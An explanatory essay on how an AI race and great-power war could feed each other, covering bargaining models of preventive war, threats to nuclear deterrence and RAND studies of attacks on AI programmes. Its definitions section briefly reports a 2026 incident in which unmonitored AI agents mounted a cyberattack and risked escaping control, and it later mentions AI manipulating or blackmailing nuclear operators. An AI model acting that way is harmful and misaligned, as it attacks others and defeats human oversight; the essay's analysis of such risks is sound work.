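# How AI development and the risk of great-power war affect each other

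## What great-power war and advanced AI have to do with each other

Great-power war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are two of the dangers that researchers most often name as threats that could end civilisation or permanently cripple it. Each could make the other more likely. A government that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power from AI has a reason to fight while it still can, and a government that is fighting, or expects to, has a reason to use AI before anyone knows whether it is safe. Estimates of catastrophic risk usually list the two dangers separately. In 2023, many leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement for the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, that also listed them separately, placing extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Estimates that treat the two dangers as independent may misjudge both.

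### The terms

A great power is a state with enough military and economic weight to contest the world order. For AI, this mainly means the United States and China, with Russia as a third nuclear power. In a great-power war, such states fight each other directly, as they did in the two world wars. The Soviet war in Afghanistan was not a great-power war because the United States armed the Soviets' opponents but did not send its own army.

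Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A single AGI could write software, draft a contract and plan a supply route about as well as the people who do those jobs now. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it can only play chess. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

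Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* recounts a July 2026 incident that came close. A swarm of poorly monitored OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) mounted a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI could still shut down the computing service it used for training, and did. If the agents had copied themselves to machines that nobody could find and kept working there, people would have lost control of them.

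An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as a world dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. A nuclear war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not qualify. So neither great-power war nor AGI is an existential catastrophe in itself, and much of the argument is about how likely each is to lead to one.

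### Three causal routes

AI can make war more likely. A state that expects a rival's AI to leave it much weaker may consider a preventive attack before that happens. Even without that motive, AI in weapons and command systems can give decision-makers less time in a crisis or mislead them.

War and rivalry can make AI more dangerous. A government afraid of losing will deploy systems that it would otherwise have tested for longer, and it will hide the work from outside critics. The expectation of war creates the same pressure, even if no fighting breaks out.

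A wider condition can also raise both dangers. For instance, a collapse of trust between Washington and Beijing would make a fight over Taiwan more likely and an agreement on AI safety less likely, even if neither caused the other. Writers on catastrophic risk call such a condition a risk factor.

In practice these routes overlap. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States already dispute its status. An AI race makes the island more valuable to both countries, which raises the chance that a crisis there becomes a war. A war there would change who could build advanced AI and the pressure they would face.

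### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues instead focus on the risks a state takes when it races to reach AGI or superintelligence before its rival. They describe a "triple risk": the rival may overtake it, the race may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of AI altogether.

They briefly address the risk of being overtaken, noting that at most one party can win a race and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. They also describe several ways AI could lead to war. Faster military AI leaves less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that is losing ground might hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI capability is harder to measure than the number of planes and missiles, so two governments could look at the same balance of power and each conclude that it would win. One of them might also enter a confrontation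 without knowing that a secret cyberattack had compromised its forces.

The risk of losing control of AI has no real counterpart in earlier arms races. Rendall and colleagues assume that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, which favours whoever takes the least care. A race also leaves less time for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. If that work fails, it hardly matters which state came first, because the winner could not direct the superintelligence it had built.

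War and loss of control threaten everyone, while being overtaken is mainly a danger to the loser. Being overtaken belongs on the list because fear of it drives the other two dangers, by tempting one side to strike and both sides to rush AI development. The scheme covers the dangers of racing, so it leaves out conditions that would raise the risk of war and of an AI disaster without any race.

### How AI could make war less likely

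AI might also help keep the peace. Fast economic growth could ease the scarcity that states fight over. AI could help monitor arms-control agreements, and it might give leaders advice less distorted by emotion and wishful thinking than their own judgment. Rendall and colleagues set out these possibilities before arguing that a race is dangerous. They add that AGI might let states make binding commitments. This would matter a good deal, since states sometimes fight because they can't make believable promises about their future conduct.

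A bolder version appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states can badly misjudge their rivals' capabilities and intentions. In her view, a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that speed itself makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security.

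Kreps's argument depends on transparency, with rivals able to see roughly what each other has, but competition gives each of them a reason to hide it. The collection's editors raise the same doubt. Growth calms relations when both sides share in it, but uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power are among the oldest explanations of war, going back to Thucydides. The peaceful effects are plausible, but most of them require AI that already works well and that more than one side can use. The dangers can start earlier, as soon as leaders expect such AI to arrive.

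### How close the technology is

How soon leaders should expect advanced AI depends largely on when AI can do AI research. Once AI systems design their successors with little human input, progress could speed up sharply. AI companies call this process recursive self-improvement, and a runaway version of it is called an intelligence explosion.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A November update under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was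 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The difference between an AI intern that can take on several days' work and an agent that fails at half of its short tasks is supervision. Over six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down.

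Outside forecasters have moved their dates earlier. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI's main US rival, is now progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasting group AI Futures Project built on that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers. The group's simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

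Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4%, and the forecasters have not settled why it was wrong. That is a good reason to take the acceleration seriously, but not to trust any forecast down to the month. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even. By contrast, 2,778 AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047.

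### Who leads, and how Americans talk about it

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have trailed American ones by months on the main measures of general ability throughout the past year. She identifies the supply of advanced chips and memory as the constraint holding China back. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power is of little use for AI without chips to run on it.

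The gap in chips is very wide. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment* relays an estimate that China's Huawei will reach 4% of the total computing capacity of the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimate comes from a policy paper in which Anthropic urges Washington to protect the American lead. Anthropic therefore has an interest in the conclusion, but Qian's account is consistent with it. It is less certain how long a lead in chips protects a lead in models. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the finished model.

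American leaders mostly describe the AI contest with China as a race that somebody will win. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins, and said in September 2026 that only China would gain from a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has gone furthest. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the China scholar Matt Sheehan paraphrases him as saying that a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and hold the country in permanent subservience.

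Bessent describes a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Sheehan doubts that AI would give a state such a lead, and reports that nuclear-security specialists find the idea hard to accept. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not allow a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that a false belief that such a strike is possible could be enough to start a war.

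Even Americans who want to slow AI development think in terms of the US lead over China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that US companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pass them. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds another flaw in Amodei's argument, which is that he warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that Chinese AI will stay under the control of the state that built it.

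US policy toward China is less consistently competitive than the talk suggests. The US government has let Nvidia sell its capable H200 chips to China with some conditions, and Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in November that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues think that China is probably not racing, at least so far. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest that it is rushing to build superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations linked to the United States had constructed almost the whole story of China seeking dominance through superintelligence. Much of the lobbying came from technology companies, which stand to gain from it.

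Chinese policy fits this reading fairly well. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), Beijing's stated aims for 2030 are a $100 billion AI industry and more than $1 trillion of added value in other sectors. Its main programme, "AI+", aims to put AI into factories, hospitals and laboratories. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) likewise describes officials intent on wide domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer.

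The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies, and it has grown during 2026. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May showed that Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, is committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot, another lab, has the same stated goal, and that other Chinese developers talk to investors about recursive self-improvement. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier in taking these ambitions so seriously. He also thinks the companies see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and use the results.

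The Chinese state has also begun to describe AI in stronger terms. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes a top official who in September called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that threatens human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own opinion. But it shows that the idea of superintelligence has reached the Party's press, which could lead Beijing towards restraint or a programme of its own. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes Chinese companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they believe in human-level AI but have not yet taken in what might come after it.

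That seems about right for the companies. Public evidence suggests that the Chinese state is trying to catch up, become self-sufficient in chips and spread AI through the economy, but not that it is running a crash programme to build superintelligence. A secret programme is possible, but it would have to compete for China's scarce chips.

All of this could change. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of an AI race becomes widely accepted, and some people in China already fear a rival's superintelligence. A viral WeChat post, supposedly by a DeepSeek engineer, compared Anthropic building superintelligence to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

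## Why a rival's coming AI advantage could make war look rational

War destroys things that both sides want, so if two governments could foresee how a war between them would end, both would do better to agree to that result without fighting. Fearon (1995), who later wrote about AGI, argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the central puzzle about war is why governments fight anyway. To explain a war, one has to show that a government expected to gain by fighting and also why it could not get a better deal by bargaining.

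Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each of them 20. Each expects 30 from fighting, which is an average gain of 50 minus the cost of 20. Both would do better with any division that gives each side more than 30, such as an even split. A costlier war widens the range of such deals, so a war between nuclear powers, which could be the costliest, is the hardest kind to explain.

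Fearon finds two answers that hold up, one of which is private information. A government knows things about its own forces and resolve that its rival does not, and it can get better terms by exaggerating them. Often it can't prove its strength even if it wants to, because explaining how it planned to win would help the other side prepare. A secret cyberweapon is an extreme case, since the target could repair the flaw it exploits once it knew about it. As a result, each side may hold out for more than the other will give.

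The other answer is a commitment problem. No authority can enforce agreements between states, so a deal that suits both sides today will fail if one will have good reason to break it later. Fearon also considers a third answer, that some disputes are over things nobody can divide, such as who sits on a throne, but finds it less convincing because states can usually offer something else in compensation.

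*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that scholars had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. Private information does not explain long wars well, because after a few years of fighting each side knows the other's strength. It also gives an odd account of why Britain went to war in 1939. Britain made larger and larger concessions while unsure what Hitler wanted, and went to war once it was fairly sure. If ignorance had been the only obstacle, knowing more should have led to a settlement.

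Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power are a common cause of several kinds of war. A state that is weak now but will soon be strong has to promise its rival future concessions to avoid a war. Once it is strong, it will be able to break those promises. The rival can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. A state close to an AI breakthrough would have the same trouble making its promises believable.

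### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state launches a preventive attack because it expects to be much weaker later, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike, as when a rival seems ready to fire missiles during a crisis. Bombing a rival's data centres in peacetime to stop it from building superintelligence would be preventive.

Fearon argues that a state fighting a preventive war fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, rather than invasion. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it could have used its control of oil to extract large concessions. Similarly, China could fear American superintelligence without expecting an American invasion, because it might expect to have to give way on Taiwan, trade and whatever else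 Washington cared about. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other or is unusually greedy.

To explain pre-emption, Fearon compares two states to gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no one to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it. In his model, no peaceful division of what is at stake can last if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined war costs, measured as shares of the stakes. Fearon doubts that this pure case has ever occurred, even in July 1914, because Europe's leaders had until then lived at peace with the same armies and railways. More often, a first-strike advantage makes other disputes harder to settle.

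Powell shows that preemptive attacks, like preventive ones, can stem from a shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, and this amounts to a sudden shift. AI could create either danger. A state that expects its rival to take the lead in AI has a reason to start a preventive war years ahead. If AI made one side's missiles easier to find, both sides would have more reason to fire early in a crisis.

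### When fighting now beats waiting

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large the shift has to be. Two states, one of them in decline, divide something worth 1 in every period, without end, such as influence over a region. If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability q1, and the winner keeps everything from then on. Fighting also causes the declining state a one-time loss of c. It values each period's gains at d times those of the period before, where d is less than 1. Everything at stake, now and later, is therefore worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d).

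Fighting now is worth q1/(1 − d) − c to the declining state.

To work out the value of peace, start with what the rising state can offer. In the current period it can give up everything, which is worth 1. In the next period it is stronger, and the declining state's chance of winning has fallen to q2. From then on the rising state will concede only enough to prevent a war, which is what the declining state could get by fighting at that point: q2/(1 − d) − c. If that figure is negative, the rising state can concede nothing, because its rival would rather lose the stakes than fight for them. The future is therefore worth the larger of 0 and q2/(1 − d) − c, multiplied by d because it comes one period later. The declining state fights when

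q1/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, q2/(1 − d) − c)

Fearon's published inequality leaves out the floor at zero, so it applies only when a later war would still be worth something to the declining state.

Suppose d = 0.9, which makes the whole stakes worth 10, and the declining state's chance of winning falls from q1 = 0.5 to q2 = 0.05. If the cost of war is c = 2, fighting now is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to the declining state. Fighting later would be worth 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the rising state would not have to concede anything after the first period, and the best peace the declining state could get is worth 1. The declining state therefore fights. Both states would have preferred a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, but the rising state cannot credibly promise to honour one. If c = 8, fighting now is worth −3, so the declining state accepts the peace. In this example, the declining state prefers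 peace once c exceeds 4, or 40% of everything at stake.

Nobody can be sure that AI will shift power this much, so suppose the shift happens with probability s. If it doesn't happen, the balance stays even, and at c = 2 the declining state can still get 3 from the next period onwards. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 × (1 − s), or 3.7 − 2.7s. Fighting is worth 3, so it is the better choice if s is above about 0.26. A state might therefore rationally fight over a shift it thought unlikely.

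| Cost of war (c) | Value of fighting now | Value of peace if the shift is certain | Chance of a shift needed for war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | above about 0.26 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | above about 0.44 |
| 8 | −3 | 1 | no chance is high enough |

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in nine equal steps instead of one, then at c = 2 fighting is never worthwhile for it, because at each step the rising state can concede enough to make up for the next small loss. But a single drop from 0.5 to 0.4 is enough for war.

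Powell measures the destruction from war as a share of the stakes. His condition for war between patient states is that the shift in the chance of winning must exceed the share that war destroys divided by the share that it leaves. The shift must therefore exceed 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, and 100 points, which is impossible, if it would destroy half. On these assumptions, no shift in power could justify a war that devastated the country that started it.

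The model's answer could change if its assumptions were relaxed. It assumes that each state acts as a single person who knows the odds and costs of war. Powell shows that leaders may choose war if they expect it to help them stay in power, even when a settlement would be better for the country as a whole. The model also assumes that the rising state cannot slow its own rise. Fearon points out that it may want to limit its new strength or give some of it away, because doing so could prevent an attack. Whether a state could do this credibly with AI is a separate question.

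The model also assumes that victory settles the dispute permanently, which it seldom does in practice. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting removes a commitment problem unless it destroys one of the states. If a state wrecked its rival's data centres and the rival rebuilt them, the attacker would face the same choice again, against a more hostile opponent.

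The floor at zero, which matters most for AI, means that in the worst peace the declining state loses only the things in dispute. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the worse possibility that a government might fear for its country's survival once a rival had powerful AI. If leaders value subjugation at −5 instead of 0, the best peace in the example is worth 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. Fighting at c = 8 is worth −3, so even a very destructive war becomes rational. In the model, war between nuclear powers is hard to justify unless leaders fear losing nearly everything, so whether it looks rational depends heavily on how large an advantage AI could give.

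### How large a lead AI could give

A decisive strategic advantage of the kind Bessent describes would permanently reduce the declining state's chance of winning a war to near zero. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2014 as an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination".

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of dominance. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals in most ways, but they could still answer an attack with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also disarm them. Subnuclear dominance might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure, or from much better drones. The model suggests that even this lead could cause a war if the expected losses looked small enough.

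The usual route to either degree of dominance is fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. They do not assume a proportional speedup in progress, but even a tenfold one would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, concludes that superintelligence will give whoever has it "a decisive economic and military advantage."

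This would matter partly because it could turn a short lead, such as America's present one over China, into a long one. If American progress became ten times faster and Chinese progress did not, a six-month gap would equal five years of progress at the old rate. The speedup would also compress the shift in power into a few months, leaving little time for the gradual concessions that can keep the peace when power shifts slowly.

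A lead in AI takes time to become a lead in weapons. In his 2025 essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production lines and trained units before it can win a battle. Each of these involves thousands of decisions by people with different goals and information. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites historical work on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. Robotics has advanced slowly, and armies still need large numbers of weapons. If adoption takes many years, power shifts more gradually and the case for fighting early is weaker.

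They also doubt that the leader could get far enough ahead. Very advanced AI might easily defeat a country using today's systems but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. Followers can narrow the gap by training their models on the answers of better ones, which is called distillation, or by stealing the better models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the security of AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level means protection against a determined, well-resourced state. The leader also needs to keep control of its AI, and very fast progress makes that harder.

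Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think these arguments settle the matter. Better AI might find more efficient ways of training the next generation, so that the leader advanced faster than rivals could copy it. It might also make the leader's computers much harder to break into. Even a short lead would not be safe, because by Powell's reasoning, a state that expects its advantage to fade has a reason to use it while it lasts.

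A large lead in AI seems more likely than an equally large lead in military power. Automated research could plausibly widen the technical gap within a year, but turning a technical lead into usable force depends on slower work, such as manufacturing. Cyberweapons are the main exception because they need little manufacturing.

### Whether AI could defeat a second strike

A state has second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Attacking a rival that has this capability risks devastating retaliation. A state that is confident its own weapons would survive a future attack also has less reason to fight now, because it has less to fear from being overtaken.

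In a 2025 essay, Fearon compares war between conventionally armed states to a wrestling match, which size and skill decide. He compares a serious confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even with a weaker army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons protect it quite well against invasion. Fearon concludes that neither faster growth nor better drones would let a country with AGI conquer a nuclear power. He allows that AI could help a state seize less vital territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

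Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could end the restraint that nuclear weapons have imposed since the late 1950s. To overcome that restraint, a country would have to use AI to find and destroy nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons, disable the networks that control them, or stop them in flight. A successful first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours, because the defender could not retaliate.

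Submarines and mobile launchers are the hardest targets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might make the ocean "transparent", exposing every missile submarine, and might locate every mobile launcher on land. It could do this by combining faint signals from many sensors that no human team could read together. The attacker would still have to track every submarine, launcher and bomber until it could hit them all at almost the same moment.

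Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could be confident that such a strike would succeed. The strike would depend on thousands of steps by sensors, missiles and people, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. If a plan needed a thousand independent steps to work, each with a 99.9% chance, it would succeed only about 37% of the time. A real plan would include some backups, but the attacker would be guessing at many of the odds. The defender could make the strike harder by using decoys, choosing its moves at random, keeping more bombers in the air, or moving missile submarines into lakes, out of reach of enemy anti-submarine forces.

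Edward Geist, whose work Fearon draws on, goes further and argues from results in computer science that the problem of combining all the sensor data can't be solved in practice. This argument is weaker than the practical ones, because such results usually concern exact answers or the hardest cases, and an attacker might need only a good approximation.

An attack on command networks would require fewer missiles. If AI could break into a rival's nuclear communications, the weapons might survive but never receive an order to launch. Fearon's answer is to keep the crucial systems physically separate from outside networks and to protect radio messages with strong encryption and printed code tables. The loss of communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. Fearon concedes he has no good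 answer to an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the people who run these systems.

Missile defence looks even harder. Hendrycks and colleagues list a system that could stop every incoming missile as a possible AI superweapon, but they note that the American attempt to build one during the Cold War proved unfeasible. Fearon adds that attackers can overwhelm a defence with decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. A state that no longer trusted its missiles to get through could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities. Russia appears to have developed its nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly in response to American missile defence, which does not use AGI.

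In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)* (80,000 Hours, 2026), two specialists on AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace share Fearon's general view. Patell and Guest explain why undermining nuclear deterrence is so hard. An attacker has to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level its leaders could accept, even if it doesn't rule out retaliation entirely, and a handful of surviving warheads could destroy several cities.

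Fearon's argument is weakest on timing. His countermeasures would work only if the defender had them in place soon enough, and the defender too needs factories, tests and trained crews. If it learned of a breakthrough late, its old forces might be exposed for months or years. Rendall and colleagues also reject Fearon's reluctance to reason about a superintelligence that nobody can yet describe. They reply that something can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is fair, but it gives no reason to think that a disarming strike is likely either. The sceptics have the stronger case about AI that speeds up known kinds of weapons and sensors, but nobody has good grounds for confidence about AI far beyond human ability.

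### Why a false belief can be enough

Leaders decide whether to fight based on what they expect, so q2 and s are their estimates. A state that wrongly believes its rival will soon be able to disarm it has the same reason to attack as one that is right. The rival may not correct the mistake. It cannot easily prove that it has no secret weapon, and it may not want to, because a reputation for strength helps it bargain.

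Patell and Guest say an adversary might doubt that a decisive AI advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. If leaders gave each of these a 60% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were, the combined chance would be about 22%, just below the 26% needed for war at c = 2. At 70% each, it would be about 34%, which is enough. Moderate changes of opinion could therefore decide whether war looks rational, but only if leaders also expected it to do fairly little damage. With c at 8 and the worst peace worth nothing, war would not look rational even if leaders were certain of all three.

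Such beliefs can form on thin evidence. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts repeatedly treated the private company's achievement as a sign of American state power. A government that thinks this way may prepare for a military programme that does not exist.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that disbelief could also make preventive war less likely, because officials with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. That disbelief is harder to rely on than it was a few years ago, now that Bessent and the Party journal *Qiushi* have publicly discussed the subject. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would be greatest if a government could see that its rival's best AI was already improving itself rapidly. A state might then risk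 nuclear war to stop its rival, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

A long-planned nuclear first strike remains the least likely result. Fearon argues in his 2025 essay that few leaders would gamble on an untested plan, even if they thought their chances had improved. He is more worried about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Both dangers could arise even if the technology did not work. Stealing the rival's AI, or attacking its data centres without nuclear weapons, would also look much less destructive than all-out war, but could still lead to it.

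False beliefs can also change how states handle their weapons in peacetime. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, presents a framework for how technical progress and beliefs about it affect the risks that states will take in bringing AI into their nuclear forces. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, reports that they warn AI could lead to arms races, riskier nuclear postures and dangerously short response times even if deterrence holds.

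Some measures that would protect a deterrent from AI would make accidents more likely. A state could program its missiles before launch and cut off all later contact so that an enemy couldn't hijack them in flight. But then nobody could call them back if the warning that prompted the launch turned out to be false.

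## Whether states would really attack a rival's AI programme

A government with a reason to launch a preventive attack may still decide against it. In their RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assess how likely such an attack would be if AI kept advancing quickly towards AGI, but they do not forecast whether it will. Using three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

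They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats both findings. If they are right, the more likely attacker is the first state to reach AGI, which at present would probably be the United States. Patell and Guest, by contrast, mainly consider an attack on the United States by a rival that fears being left behind.

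One plausible reason for the difference is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may have new ways to attack with little loss to itself. A state without AGI would be attacking a stronger opponent based on a forecast. On the other hand, the state with AGI has less to fear in the short run and could use its lead for defence instead.

### What would push a government to attack

The RAND study is based on four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI newsletter. They are the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well a preventive attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

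The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will come fast, and that the first state to develop and adopt AGI will keep its lead. A lasting lead matters because a state may prefer a short period of weakness to a war. Chinese leaders could wait if they expected to match an American AGI within a year, but waiting would look much worse if they expected the first AGI to design ever better successors and stay ahead for good. Clark adds that the risk would be lower if armies and companies adopted AI slowly.

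An attack also has to work, which with AI usually means delaying the rival's programme. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a Chinese attack sets the American programme back by nine. China then leads by three months, which might be enough if AI research is about to become fully automated. But if the United States replies with an equally damaging attack, it regains its six-month lead, both programmes are nine months late, and the two countries may be at war.

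The risks to the attacker include retaliation, lost trade and escalation from a limited strike to a general war. They vary greatly with the method. An untraceable cyberattack might carry almost no risk, while a missile strike on the Chinese or American mainland could end in a nuclear exchange.

The last variable is whether conflict seems inevitable. The RAND study defines conflict to include excessive demands by a stronger rival as well as armed attack. This variable explains why the United States would not consider bombing a British data centre. Britain might gain a great deal of power from AGI, but few Americans expect it to use that power against them.

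These conditions must all hold at once. In the study's most dangerous case, leaders believe AGI will leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them. They also believe they can prevent this by force without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. Both beliefs are hard to hold at once, because an enemy bent on destroying a country is unlikely to respond to an attack with restraint.

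Chinese leaders may not hold even the first belief. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, argues that American AI projects are probably not secure enough to stop China from following their technical progress. But it also says that doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. China might therefore see what American companies were doing without being alarmed.

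RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper on how states might respond if a rival seemed about to win the AGI race, suggests that uncertainty about what AGI would do could make the pressure to act especially strong. The same uncertainty could also discourage leaders from taking a great risk to counter a danger of unclear size and timing.

In a later article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND summarises, Burdette and three colleagues examine six ways AI could lead to war, including preventive war. In the others, AI encourages opportunistic aggression, makes fighting cheaper, causes upheaval at home that leaders try to deflect through conflict abroad, sets off a military accident or gives leaders bad advice. They think none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises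 and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. Those restraints have worked mainly when power shifted over years, so they are less reassuring about a shift that takes months.

### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the closest precedent, because a first bomb can also change the balance of power abruptly. The political scientist Levy argues that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke a preventive attack when they cross an important military threshold, and gives the nuclear threshold as the clearest example.

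Attacks on nuclear programmes are fairly common. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when nuclear facilities or materials were targeted in a country without nuclear weapons. In 1942 British commandos tried to destroy a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, which the Allies believed was the main chokepoint of Germany's bomb programme. The raid failed, and the Allies attacked the plant several more times. Germany turned out to be far from building a bomb. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so they did not have to worry about starting one.

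#### The Soviet Union, 1945–1950

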